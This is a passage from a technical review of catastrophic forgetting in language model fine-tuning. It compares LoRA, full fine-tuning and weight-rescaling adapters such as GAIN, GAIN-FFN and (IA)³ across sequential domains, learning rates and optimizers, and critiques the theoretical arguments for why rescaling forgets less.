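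Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, which could explain LoRA's weak learning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) searched for the best rate for each method on a BERT-like encoder that classified prompts by safety, and found 0.00005 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full fine-tuning. By these figures, Pandey's rate was too low for LoRA and too high for full fine-tuning, and both errors would widen the gap in forgetting.

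Pandey attributes LoRA's stability mainly to the frozen weights rather than to low rank. A model with all 12 layers frozen and only its classifier trained forgot 3.1 points, close to LoRA's 2.6 in the same set of runs. Training the last layer as well raised forgetting to 13.2 points. But a model that can change only its classifier also learns less, so this test can't show whether it forgot little because freezing protected earlier learning or because it learned little from new tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite in a sequence of tasks with RoBERTa, where accuracy on earlier tasks fell faster under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. They attributed this to the intruder dimensions that accumulated with each merged adapter.

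Even a well-tuned BERT experiment would be weak evidence about perplexity in a generative model. A classifier here chooses between two labels, so its accuracy misses many small shifts in probability that change perplexity. The four tasks also don't measure how much of its original ability to predict missing words BERT kept, and a model could lose much of that ability and still classify film reviews correctly.

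### One learning rate or many

Liu and colleagues challenged the 2024 finding by comparing each method's full frontier of trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Their GPT-2 models had about 123 million weights and were pretrained on 8 billion tokens of web text. For the mathematics data, they ran full fine-tuning at four learning rates, and LoRA at five learning rates for each of four ranks from 4 to 128. They tested the models every 300 steps.

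For every LoRA checkpoint, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. A more thorough search for full fine-tuning can't explain this, because LoRA was run with twenty combinations of rank and learning rate and full fine-tuning with four settings. Higher LoRA ranks, which restrict the update less, also generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

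They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for one epoch on the same mathematics instructions that Biderman and colleagues used. The learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for full fine-tuning and from 0.00005 to 0.0005 for LoRA, again with ranks 16, 64 and 256. Full fine-tuning had the better frontier here too.

When Liu and colleagues kept only the Llama runs at each method's best learning rate for mathematics, they saw the 2024 pattern again. At smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to score higher on both mathematics and general questions.

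Both results can come from the same set of runs, as an invented example shows. Suppose full fine-tuning scores 65% on mathematics and 55% on general questions at its best learning rate for mathematics, while LoRA scores 61% and 60% at its own best rate. LoRA seems to trade some learning for better retention. But if full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate scores 62% and 61%, it beats LoRA on both measures. A study that compared only each method's best mathematics run would leave out this lower-rate run.

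Two LoRA ranks showed a similar effect. At each rank's best learning rate for mathematics, the model trained at rank 64 forgot more than the one trained at rank 256, although higher ranks usually lead to more forgetting. Training at rank 256 had failed at the highest learning rate, 0.0005, so its best successful run used a lower one.

Liu and colleagues' challenge omits an important test, the code comparison in which LoRA had its 18.5-point advantage. At seven billion weights, they tested only mathematics instructions, for which the earlier figures already favoured full fine-tuning. A lower learning rate for full fine-tuning might have narrowed LoRA's advantage on code with little loss in code score, because Biderman and colleagues found two other rates at which full fine-tuning reached at least 90% of its best code score. Whether it would have eliminated an advantage of that size is unknown.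 Liu and colleagues also studied only one stage of fine-tuning, so their frontiers do not show how either method behaves over a sequence of domains.

### Why the pretraining optimizer matters

The result for full fine-tuning depends on using the same kind of optimizer as in pretraining. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW rescales each weight's change separately, while Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives its update roughly equal strength in every singular direction.

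Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 with AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuned both models with each optimizer. On mathematics, code and general instructions, fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent could also learn the new tasks, but they forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning.

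Their explanation starts from the curvature formula for forgetting. With several approximations, the formula for one weight matrix reduces to

Forgetting ∝ ½ E[‖ΔW x‖²]

Here ΔW is the change to the matrix, x is an input the layer receives from pretraining text, and E is the average over that text. An update is therefore safe if it barely changes the layer's output on those inputs.

The optimizer used in pretraining affects those inputs. They were sparser in the AdamW model, with more of their size in a few large entries, and more evenly spread in the Muon model. Suppose an update changes each weight by at most 0.01. For an input of length 1, each output can then change by at most 0.01 if the input has only one non-zero entry, but by up to 0.1 if it has 100 equal entries of 0.1.

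Limiting the change to each weight, as AdamW roughly does, protects a model better when its inputs are sparse than when they are evenly spread. Muon limits how much the whole update can amplify any input, so the limit on the output change depends on the input's length, not on how many entries that length is spread across. This suits a Muon-pretrained model because its inputs are more even.

Liu and colleagues say that LoRA fits neither pattern. When AdamW trains A and B, it limits the changes to each matrix separately, but their product can change W in a different way. The theory assumes that the new task's loss falls in proportion to the weight change and that each optimizer shapes the inputs as expected. It helps explain the GPT-2 results, but those results are better evidence than the theory.

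Matching the optimizer improves the trade-off from a given starting model, but it doesn't show which optimizer to use from the beginning. The Muon model started with a lower loss on all three kinds of fine-tuning data. When each model kept its own optimizer, Muon's trade-off was better on general instructions, slightly better on code, and slightly worse on mathematics.

An optimizer mismatch probably doesn't explain Biderman and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with LionW, and its developers pretrained it with AdamW, but Liu and colleagues place both optimizers in the same family. A mismatch is a greater concern in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on four sets of questions with plain gradient descent. LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot similar amounts when they learned nearly the same amount. On medical questions, for example, full fine-tuning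 learned 191 and forgot 264, while LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286. This is useful evidence against an automatic advantage for LoRA, but another optimizer might have reduced the forgetting under either method.

### A billion tokens per domain

Of these experiments, the two baselines in Ganguli's paper are the closest to sequential domain adaptation. Both started from a pretrained GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million weights, and were trained on a billion tokens from each of six domains in turn: educational web prose, Python, mathematical web pages, biomedical abstracts, Chinese web text and JavaScript. One baseline used full fine-tuning and the other used LoRA at rank 256.

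Measured by backward transfer, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, scoring −0.393 against −0.541. These scores mean that perplexity on earlier domains rose by an average of 39% with LoRA and 54% with full fine-tuning after the model had trained on them.

| Domain, in training order | Full, just trained | Full, at the end | LoRA, just trained | LoRA, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 17.88 | 28.84 | 17.88 | 22.90 |
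| Python | 2.53 | 3.61 | 2.86 | 3.96 |
| Mathematics | 11.32 | 18.04 | 13.23 | 18.64 |
| Biomedical | 10.33 | 18.60 | 12.37 | 18.15 |
| Chinese | 4.61 | 5.87 | 5.91 | 8.42 |
| JavaScript | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.63 |

After the prose stage, the two models had almost identical perplexity on all six domains, which suggests that both trained all their weights in that stage. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on each of the five later domains, with perplexity 11% to 28% higher just after training.

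The fully fine-tuned model finished with lower perplexity than the LoRA model on four of the six domains, including three of the five earlier ones. Its perplexity over the five earlier domains, computed from the average loss, was about 4.5% lower than LoRA's. Full fine-tuning had this slight lead even though it had forgotten more, because it had also learned more.

That average doesn't show how much the two methods differed on prose. LoRA's final perplexity on English prose was 22.90, compared with 28.84 for full fine-tuning, so a developer would prefer LoRA unless they mainly needed Chinese, where full fine-tuning finished at 5.87 and LoRA at 8.42. LoRA forgot more Chinese even in relative terms, as its perplexity rose 42%, compared with 27% for full fine-tuning.

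HellaSwag accuracy ended at 38.2% for LoRA and 36.2% for full fine-tuning. This two-point gap is no larger than the sampling error on 500 questions, so it does little to show which method forgets less.

Ganguli also trained the LoRA and full fine-tuning baselines from random weights. LoRA forgot less, with backward transfer of −1.005 compared with −1.170 for full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning finished with lower perplexity on five of the six domains. On biomedical text, full fine-tuning's perplexity rose by a larger factor, from 11.78 to 43.29, but still ended below LoRA's, which rose from 17.61 to 49.49.

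Neither method kept these models writing prose. After the Python stage, Ganguli gave them the opening "The history of artificial intelligence began in". The fully fine-tuned model wrote a few sentences about neural networks, then switched to a list of function arguments and Python code. The LoRA model wrote "the mid-1950s", followed by a copyright notice and a software licence of the kind found at the top of Python files. The LoRA model had a much lower prose perplexity at that point (49.23 versus 65.72), but its answer still went off topic. After the Chinese stage, both models began the same answer in English and continued it in Chinese.

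These samples come from one prompt and from the models that started with random weights, so they illustrate a kind of failure but don't show how often it happens. The perplexity results are also limited because Ganguli does not report the learning rates. Readers cannot tell whether either baseline was near its best setting, or whether full fine-tuning would have forgotten less of the prose at a lower rate.

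### The claim that survives

LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning at commonly used settings. It did so in Biderman and colleagues' code experiments, in Pandey's classification sequence, and, as measured by average backward transfer, in Ganguli's baselines. This makes LoRA useful to a developer who has no time to search for better settings and can accept weaker learning.

There is also some evidence that LoRA forgets less than other adapter methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods in 12 settings, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine. But a low-rank update gives little protection if training makes it large enough. In one of the other three settings, where tuning had selected an unusually high learning rate, LoRA forgot the most.

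The evidence does not support the stronger claim that LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning. Full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, and the two methods forgot similar amounts at equal learning in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. The main exception is instruction fine-tuning on code with Llama 2 7B, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning's best code score and kept far more general ability. In Marchetta and colleagues' two-task theory, LoRA's advantage at equal learning depended on how specialised the network had already become, so the theory allows for both outcomes. Repeating the code experiment over a full grid of learning rates for both methods would show whether LoRA's advantage on code is real or another effect of choosing the learning rate only by how well the model learns the new task.

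## Methods that rescale the model's existing weights

Scaling-based methods restrict training far more than LoRA does, because they add nothing to a weight matrix and can only strengthen or weaken what it already computes. Researchers first built them to save memory and training data, and Yao and colleagues later argued that the same restriction prevents forgetting. In their experiments, models trained with scaling forgot much less than models trained with LoRA. However, they used a poor learning rate for LoRA on several models, and models trained with scaling also forget more when they learn more.

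### (IA)³

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, introduced (IA)³ as a way to teach a model a new task from a few dozen examples. The name stands for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". In each layer, (IA)³ learns three lists of factors, l_k, l_v and l_ff:

key = l_k ⊙ (W_K x)

value = l_v ⊙ (W_V x)

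feed-forward output = W_down (l_ff ⊙ f(W_up x))

Here x is the input to the block, f is the feed-forward block's nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The key factors change how strongly tokens attend to one another. An attention head compares a query with a key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. Key factors of 1.1 and 0.9 change the sum to 3.3 + 1.8 = 5.1, and they make the first entry count for more and the second for less in every comparison. The value factors change how much of each entry one token passes to another, and the feed-forward factors amplify or reduce individual features in the expanded list.

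The factors start at 1. When a developer merges them into the weights after training, the key and value factors multiply the rows of W_K and W_V. The feed-forward factors multiply the columns of W_down rather than the rows of W_up, because they apply after the nonlinear function.

Liu, Tam and colleagues also wanted one model to handle a batch of examples from different tasks. This is easy if the factors are kept separate from the model's weights, because each example can use its own task's factors. For a model with 11 billion weights, the factors for one task take up 4.2 MB, so the factors for 10,000 tasks need about as much space as the model.

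On T0-3B, a model with three billion weights, (IA)³ reached a median accuracy of 64.6% after training on 20 to 70 examples per dataset, compared with 63.3% for full fine-tuning. It was the only adapter method in the comparison to beat full fine-tuning. The tasks were all classification or multiple choice. With so few examples, tightly restricting what training can change can help by preventing overfitting, so this result is weak evidence of how well scaling learns a large new domain.

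### GAIN and GAIN-FFN

GAIN has one factor for each input of the attention output projection, W_O. If z is the list of numbers that the attention heads produce together, the block's output changes from W_O z to

W_O (s ⊙ z) = (W_O S) z

where S has the factors s on its diagonal. GAIN-FFN also scales the feed-forward activations, exactly as (IA)³ does.

The factors can be merged into the weights, so the merged model needs no extra computation. Suppose one output has weights (2, −1) and inputs (3, 4), so its value is 6 − 4 = 2. Factors of 1.1 and 0.9 change the inputs to (3.3, 3.6), and the output becomes 6.6 − 3.6 = 3. Changing the weights to (2.2, −0.9) and leaving the inputs alone gives the same result.

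GAIN cannot change an input's contribution to one output without scaling its contributions to all the others by the same factor, because each factor multiplies a whole column of W_O. For example, if an input contributes 0.2 to one output and 0.4 to another, a factor of 1.5 changes these contributions to 0.3 and 0.6.

This restriction still holds after many domains. If a developer merges the factors after each domain and resets them to 1, the successive factors for each input multiply, so after eight domains the total change to W_O is still one number per input. By contrast, the total change from a series of merged LoRA updates can increase in rank with every domain.

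On GPT-2 Large, GAIN trains 46,080 numbers and GAIN-FFN trains 230,400. (IA)³ trains slightly more, because it scales the keys, values and feed-forward activations in all 36 layers:

36 × (1,280 + 1,280 + 5,120) = 276,480

In GPT-2 Large, GAIN-FFN is (IA)³ without the 46,080 key factors. An attention head's result is a weighted average of values, so multiplying one entry of every value by 1.1 also multiplies that entry of the result by 1.1. The value factors of (IA)³ therefore have the same effect as GAIN's factors. Yao and colleagues write that neither method is a special case of the other, which is true for models such as Mistral-7B, where several heads share the same values and GAIN can scale each head's result separately, but not for GPT-2.

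Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier adapter, *Hadamard Adapter*, that also resembles GAIN. It multiplies each entry of the attention output by a learned factor that starts at 1, then adds a learned offset that starts at 0. They chose this location after finding that full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large raised the average size of its attention outputs from about 60 to about 100. Their method also trains the model's normalisation layers. They tested it on classification, but not on retention of earlier domains.

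### Other adapters with learned scales

Many adapters learn scaling factors but are not limited to rescaling the existing weights. *DoRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction, then trains the lengths directly and changes the directions with a LoRA update. *VeRA* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2023) adds two frozen random matrices to every adapted layer and trains only the factors that scale them.

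*SVFT* (Lingam, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the singular value decomposition of W. The plain version changes only the singular values, and the other versions also train links between different singular directions. *HiRA* (Huang, Ko and colleagues, 2025) multiplies W elementwise by a low-rank matrix and adds the result to W.

In the table, a method adds new directions if it can do more than change the strength of W's existing columns or singular directions.

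| Method | New weight matrix | What it scales | Adds new directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoRA | m (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖ | The length of each column | Yes, through BA |
| VeRA | W + D₁BD₂A | Random matrices added to W | Yes, random ones |
| SVFT, plain | U(Σ + M)Vᵀ, M diagonal | The singular values of W | No |
| SVFT, other versions | U(Σ + M)Vᵀ, M not diagonal | Singular values and links between directions | Yes, as mixtures of W's own |
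| HiRA | W + W ⊙ (BA) | Each weight by its own factor | Usually, because columns can turn |

(D₁ and D₂ hold VeRA's factors on their diagonals, and the length ‖W + BA‖ is taken column by column.)

DoRA can scale a model's weights the way GAIN does. If its low-rank update BA is zero, training the column lengths changes W to WS, where S is a diagonal matrix that rescales each column. When applied to GPT-2 Large's W_O at rank 8, DoRA trains 46,080 column lengths, which matches GAIN's parameter count, plus the 737,280 parameters that LoRA trains.

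HiRA also multiplies existing weights, but it is much less restricted than GAIN. Its update can have a rank up to r times that of W, where r is the rank of BA. However, *ABBA-Adapters* (2025) points out that HiRA can reproduce a desired update better than LoRA only if dividing that update by W, weight by weight, gives a low-rank matrix.

Some evidence suggests that pure scaling limits learning. Lingam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on mathematics and tested it on school problems. The plain version of SVFT scored 40.3%, while a version with randomly chosen links between singular directions scored 50.0%. LoRA at rank 32 scored 43.1% and full fine-tuning 52.7%. The second SVFT version trained over thirty times as many parameters as the plain one, so the restriction on directions may not be the only reason for the gap between them. In *AdaDHP*, Liu, Li and colleagues similarly consider (IA)³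 too imprecise because it scales activations only along columns.

### Eight domains on GPT-2 Large

The next table compares three scaling methods to rank-1 LoRA on the eight-domain sequence that begins with medical abstracts. The lost gain for GAIN-FFN is estimated from its other two averages.

| Method | In-domain change | Final change on earlier domains | Average lost gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
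| GAIN | −10.8% | −10.5% | 0.6 |
| (IA)³ | −16.4% | −14.2% | 2.6 |
| GAIN-FFN | −17.9% | −12.9% | about 5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | −21.4% | +17.9% | 39.4 |

GAIN-FFN learned much more than GAIN and came within 3.5 points of LoRA, yet it forgot only about an eighth as much as LoRA. Stronger learning alone therefore does not easily explain LoRA's forgetting. Among the scaling methods, however, those that learned more also forgot more later. GAIN-FFN started ahead of (IA)³ on the earlier domains but finished behind it.

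The (IA)³ result is weaker evidence that multiplying weights prevents forgetting than Yao and colleagues suggest. They treat it as independent confirmation, but on GPT-2 the two methods train nearly the same set of factors. The result does show that adding key factors does not spoil retention.

DoRA is a more useful comparison because it combines the two kinds of change. It lets LoRA adjust column lengths as well, but this did not protect the earlier domains in a sequence that began with Wikipedia. Rank-8 DoRA ended at +14.2% on earlier domains and rank-8 LoRA at +11.7%, with almost identical in-domain changes of −24.2% and −24.3%. GAIN-FFN ended at −13.4% on earlier domains, with an in-domain change of −17.3%.

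### Larger models and general benchmarks

Yao and colleagues also ran the eight-domain sequence on four larger models. They then trained each model on seven domains, leaving out HellaSwag, and tested it on seven multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks. These covered school science (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), reading (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande). The last two columns show the average change in accuracy across the seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

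| Model | GAIN-FFN, final change | LoRA, final change | GAIN-FFN, benchmarks | LoRA, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −12.9% | +17.9% | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −7.0% | +28.0% | 0.0 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.6% | +36.1% | +0.9 | −3.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | −8.8% | +24.0% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | −8.1% | +19.5% | −0.1 | −6.9 |

The benchmark results agree with the perplexity changes, though the gap between GAIN-FFN and LoRA is small on GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-13B. GAIN-FFN lowered BoolQ accuracy in every model, by 0.8 to 2.5 points, while LoRA lowered it by 14.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 14.6 on Llama-2-70B.

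The difference in perplexity is too large to be due to chance. On GPT-2 Large, the final change in perplexity over three random seeds averaged −13.2% for GAIN-FFN (standard deviation 0.2 points) and +11.9% for rank-8 LoRA (0.5 points). Across random domain orders, GAIN-FFN's final change averaged −13.3% on GPT-2 Large and −8.5% on Mistral-7B, and varied by about a point on each model.

The learning rate is a more serious problem. The sequences used a rate of 0.001 for LoRA, which was too high for at least three of the larger models. When Yao and colleagues trained on medical abstracts alone, LoRA at this rate worsened perplexity on medical abstracts by 5.4% for Mistral-7B, 1.4% for Llama-2-13B and 8.3% for Llama-2-70B. At 0.0003, it improved perplexity by about 4% for all three. Because the higher rate made these models worse even at the kind of text they were training on, any forgetting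 it caused was not simply a trade-off for learning.

The full results for Mistral-7B show the same problem. Just after LoRA had trained on books, perplexity on books was 11.2% above the pretrained level. Perplexity on LAMBADA, the passages from novels, was 8.6% below the pretrained level just after training on it and 78.5% above it one stage later. LoRA's average final change in this table is +37.8%, worse than the summary figure of +28.0%. A different domain order may explain the gap, since this run began with Wikipedia. A well-tuned LoRA would therefore probably forget less than the figures for the larger models suggest.

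GAIN's average improvement on Mistral-7B also depends heavily on Wikipedia, which accounts for half of it. By the end of the sequence, perplexity was 22.1% below the pretrained level on Wikipedia, 0.8% below it on medical abstracts, and 0.3% above it on books. GAIN had barely reduced in-domain perplexity on medical abstracts (−1.2%) or books (−0.3%), so there was little improvement to lose on either.

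### More text per domain

GAIN-FFN's forgetting is easier to see with two million tokens per domain than with 200,000. The next table shows perplexity changes on GPT-2 Large for the seven domains that were followed by training on other domains.

| Domain, in training order | GAIN-FFN, just trained | GAIN-FFN, at the end | LoRA, just trained | LoRA, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | −6.8% | +1.4% | −9.7% | +22.0% |
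| Wikipedia | −17.6% | −8.6% | −24.0% | +22.1% |
| Financial text | −11.7% | −4.6% | −13.5% | +34.9% |
| Books | −12.6% | −2.3% | −12.9% | +9.2% |
| MedQA | −23.1% | −16.9% | −26.0% | +19.1% |
| LAMBADA | −25.5% | −20.7% | −29.5% | +14.9% |
| SST-2 | −22.9% | −19.9% | −26.2% | +2.2% |

GAIN-FFN lost an average of 6.9 points. The model ended up slightly worse at medical abstracts than before any fine-tuning, and it lost four-fifths of its improvement on books. Its perplexity on medical abstracts rose gradually and was still increasing in each of the last four stages. A scaling-based method can therefore lose everything it learned about a domain, even when the average over all earlier domains looks good.

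The same table has some of the best evidence for scaling. The two methods learned the books almost equally well, but GAIN-FFN then lost 10.3 points and LoRA lost 22.1. Over all seven domains, LoRA learned about 3 points more than GAIN-FFN but lost 38.0, more than five times as much.

Both methods improved about half as much on books as GAIN and LoRA had with 200,000 tokens. This may be because the 200,000-token sample held only a few books and the test passages closely resembled them. If so, the results from that sample overstate how well either method learned fiction in general.

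On Mistral-7B, GAIN-FFN's final change stayed almost the same with the larger sample, at −7.2%, while LoRA's worsened from +28.0% to +45.5%. Yao and colleagues also tried the smaller GAIN method on GPT-2 Large with five million tokens per domain, and described its behaviour as "essentially unchanged", though its improvement on earlier domains shrank from 9.8% to 8.5%, mostly because it had learned slightly less. All of these runs test the effect of more varied text rather than longer training.

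### Nineteen domains

LoRA did better on average over nineteen domains than over eight, although a longer sequence might be expected to make it forget more. Yao and colleagues added eleven domains to the original eight, including research papers, news, tweets, mathematics problems and code. Each figure in the table is an average over three seeds.

| Method | In-domain change | Final change on earlier domains |
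|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | −19.2% | −14.7% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | −25.8% | −2.0% |

By this measure, LoRA no longer damaged the earlier domains. Yao and colleagues suggest that enough varied training acts like general fine-tuning and improves predictions on most text. The new domains also included biomedical papers, which resemble the medical abstracts, and film reviews, which resemble SST-2. Training on these may have partly restored performance lost in earlier stages.

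LoRA still lost roughly 24 points between the end of each domain's training and the end of the sequence, compared with 4 or 5 for GAIN-FFN. But their final results differed by 12.7 points, about half the gap over eight domains. LoRA lost more of what it learned than GAIN-FFN did in both sequences, but whether it left earlier domains worse than the pretrained model depended on the sequence.

### An instruction-tuned model

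Yao and colleagues report the largest gap on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where GAIN-FFN ended at −20.6% and rank-8 LoRA at +56.9%. They conclude that scaling has a greater advantage on instruction-tuned models, but the rank-8 LoRA run barely learned and was probably unstable.

Rank-1 LoRA is a fairer comparison because it learned about as much as GAIN-FFN, whose in-domain change was −22.5%. It ended at +11.6% on earlier domains, which makes the gap between the methods 32 points rather than 77, not much wider than the 26 points on GPT-2 Large with the same domain order. This is still strong evidence for rescaling weights, because GAIN-FFN kept nearly all of its improvement while rank-1 LoRA lost all of its own.

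### Evidence from other researchers

No other group appears to have published a replication of the GAIN experiments or a reply to them. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest independent test, *PEFT-Arena*, which compared adapter methods after a single stage of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then measured accuracy on other mathematics problems and on three general benchmarks covering instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. The table shows changes in percentage points.

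| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, general | Llama, mathematics | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ | −0.2 | −2.3 | +2.1 | −7.3 |
| VeRA | +4.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 | −6.2 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | +7.0 | −6.7 | −3.8 | −17.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 | −3.6 | −16.5 |

(IA)³ preserved more general ability than LoRA on both models. It did not improve Qwen's mathematics, however, so it may have preserved more there only because it changed the model very little. On Llama, (IA)³ did better than LoRA on both general ability and mathematics, since LoRA made the model worse at mathematics too. Scaling did not prevent forgetting on Llama, which still lost 7.3 points of general ability with (IA)³.

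(IA)³ did worse when Qwen was trained on medical questions. The model's accuracy on medical benchmarks fell by 16.3 points, while its general score rose by 1.3. Such a large drop in the domain it had just been trained on may reflect a change in how the model formatted its answers rather than a loss of medical knowledge.

Forgetting may depend as much on how far a method moves the model as on whether it adds to the weights or rescales them. VeRA adds random directions to every adapted matrix, yet in the mathematics runs it kept slightly more general ability than (IA)³ on both models, and it learned more on Qwen. Both methods train fewer than two million parameters on these models, while rank-8 LoRA trains 12 to 20 million.

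## Explanations for why rescaling forgets less

Yao and colleagues argue on geometric grounds that GAIN forgets little because a rescaled layer can produce only the kinds of output that the pretrained layer could already produce, while LoRA can add new ones. This is true, but it probably doesn't distinguish GAIN from LoRA in practice, because the pretrained layers in question can already produce almost any output. A simpler explanation is that scaling disturbs each layer less than LoRA does. This fits much of the evidence, though nobody has tested it directly on GAIN.

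### The output-space argument

For an input x, the output Wx is a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one entry of x. The set of all possible outputs is the column space of W. For instance, if W has two columns and both are multiples of (1, 1), the layer can output (3, 3) but not (3, 2). The row space is the corresponding set for the rows of W, and any part of an input at right angles to it has no effect on the output.

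Yao and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers both spaces. For any diagonal matrix S,

row space of SW ⊆ row space of W

column space of WS ⊆ column space of W

Row i of SW is row i of W multiplied by sᵢ, so it lies in W's row space, and so does any sum of such rows. The same argument for columns proves the second line. If every factor is positive, dividing by the factors recovers W, so scaling does not change the space.

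GAIN and GAIN-FFN have the form WS, so they preserve the set of possible outputs. LoRA changes W to W + BA, where the columns of B are not constrained by those of W. Yao and colleagues infer that LoRA forgets because BA shifts outputs in directions that later layers were not trained to handle. They identify these with intruder dimensions, the new leading directions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found in LoRA-tuned matrices. The idea for GAIN came from gain modulation in neuroscience, where context changes how strongly a neuron responds but not what it responds to.

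The guarantee does not cover how (IA)³ scales keys. (IA)³ multiplies the outputs of W_K, so the adapted matrix has the form SW and preserves only the row space. In the example above, doubling the first output changes (3, 3) to (6, 3), which the original layer could not produce. Yao and colleagues nevertheless cite (IA)³'s good retention as confirmation of the proposition.

### Most outputs are already possible

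The argument matters only if there are outputs that W cannot produce. In GPT-2 Large, W_O outputs 1,280 numbers and has 1,280 columns. If those columns are independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, W_O has full rank and its column space contains every list of 1,280 numbers. LoRA's W_O + BA also outputs 1,280 numbers, so its outputs stay in that space. The same is true of W_down, which has 5,120 inputs and 1,280 outputs, if its rank is 1,280. For such matrices, the guarantee applies equally to LoRA, full fine-tuning and even replacing every weight with a random number.

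*The Intruder Threshold* makes the related objection that arguments of this kind cannot distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. Both methods add an update with no fixed relation to W, yet full fine-tuning produces almost no intruder dimensions.

The argument would be stronger for W_up, which maps 1,280 inputs to 5,120 outputs and so can span at most a quarter of the output dimensions. But neither GAIN-FFN nor LoRA changed W_up in Yao and colleagues' main comparison.

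Published measurements suggest that these matrices have nearly full rank. A square matrix of independent random numbers almost always has full rank, and *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that in one later block of Pythia, an open family of language models, W_O stayed closer to its random starting values than the value matrix did. *SMoA* (2026) draws on this work to describe pretrained transformer matrices as "numerically near full-rank". It adds that deleting their small singular values can raise perplexity, so the corresponding directions are not just noise.

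A full-rank matrix can still be much stronger in some directions than in others. *VeFA* proposes a scaling method much like GAIN and supports it with the same column-space argument. It reports that in GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-base, about two-thirds of the singular directions account for over 99% of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. Attention outputs are also uneven. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that only 74.7% of their singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, compared with 100% for feed-forward outputs.

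These figures allow a weaker version of Yao and colleagues' argument: LoRA may strengthen output directions that the pretrained layer barely used. Scaling cannot do this. For any output direction u, it changes the weights that feed that direction by at most a fixed proportion:

‖uᵀW(S − I)‖ ≤ max|sⱼ − 1| × ‖uᵀW‖

If every scaling factor is between 0.9 and 1.1, the strength of each output direction changes by at most 10%, however weak that direction was. LoRA has no such limit and can add an update of strength 1 to a direction whose original strength was 0.01.

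The methods do differ in this way, but there is little evidence that the difference causes forgetting. *VeFA* split LoRA updates to RoBERTa-large into the part inside the pretrained matrix's strong directions and the part outside them. The inside part was larger, although the outside part grew in later layers. But the strong directions make up about two-thirds of all directions, so a random update would also fall mostly inside them. These measurements therefore don't show that LoRA favours neglected directions.

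*VeFA* also reports that deleting the part of LoRA updates outside the strong directions often repaired some of the harm to other tasks. But the deletion also made the updates smaller, so a fair control would delete an equally large part from inside those directions.

The theory in *VeFA* gives no reason to expect outside directions to be worse. It treats a linear model with squared error, in which an update Δ raises the old loss by the average of ‖Δx‖² over old inputs. For a rank-1 update c·uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1, that increase is

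c² × average of (v·x)²

In the linear model, damage depends on the strength c and on how strongly old inputs activate v, but not on the output direction u. In a deep network, however, later layers may be more sensitive to some output directions than to others.

*OPLoRA* (2025) starts from the opposite diagnosis. It treats LoRA updates as risky when they stay inside the pretrained matrix's strongest directions, so it keeps updates out of those directions. A scaling update, W(S − I), acts mostly through the strongest output directions, so by this reasoning a model fine-tuned with GAIN should forget a lot.

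### Scaling also turns the singular directions

Yao and colleagues also describe GAIN's training as shifting W's singular values while barely rotating its singular vectors. Their proposition does not guarantee this. Scaling can turn the singular vectors even when it preserves the row space, as a two-by-two example shows:

W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], S = diag(2, 1), SW = [[4, 2], [1, 2]]

W's top right singular vector, the input direction it amplifies most, points at 45°. The corresponding vector for SW is the leading eigenvector of

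(SW)ᵀ(SW) = [[17, 10], [10, 8]]

Its angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 10 / (17 − 8), which gives about 32.9°. The vector has turned by 12°, but the row space is still the whole plane. Because this W is symmetric, the top output direction of WS turns by the same amount.

How far a direction turns depends on the gap between the singular values as well as on the scaling factors. W's singular values are 3 and 1, and factors of 1.06 and 0.94 would turn its top vector by only 2.6°. With the same singular vectors but singular values of 1.1 and 1.0, those factors would turn it by almost 26°. In a large matrix with many nearly equal singular values, scaling could produce a leading direction that resembles none of the pretrained ones. Scaling therefore makes intruder dimensions less likely but does not rule them out by construction, contrary to what Yao and colleagues claim.

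Scaling does limit how much the singular values can change. For positive factors,

s_min σᵢ(W) ≤ σᵢ(SW) ≤ s_max σᵢ(W)

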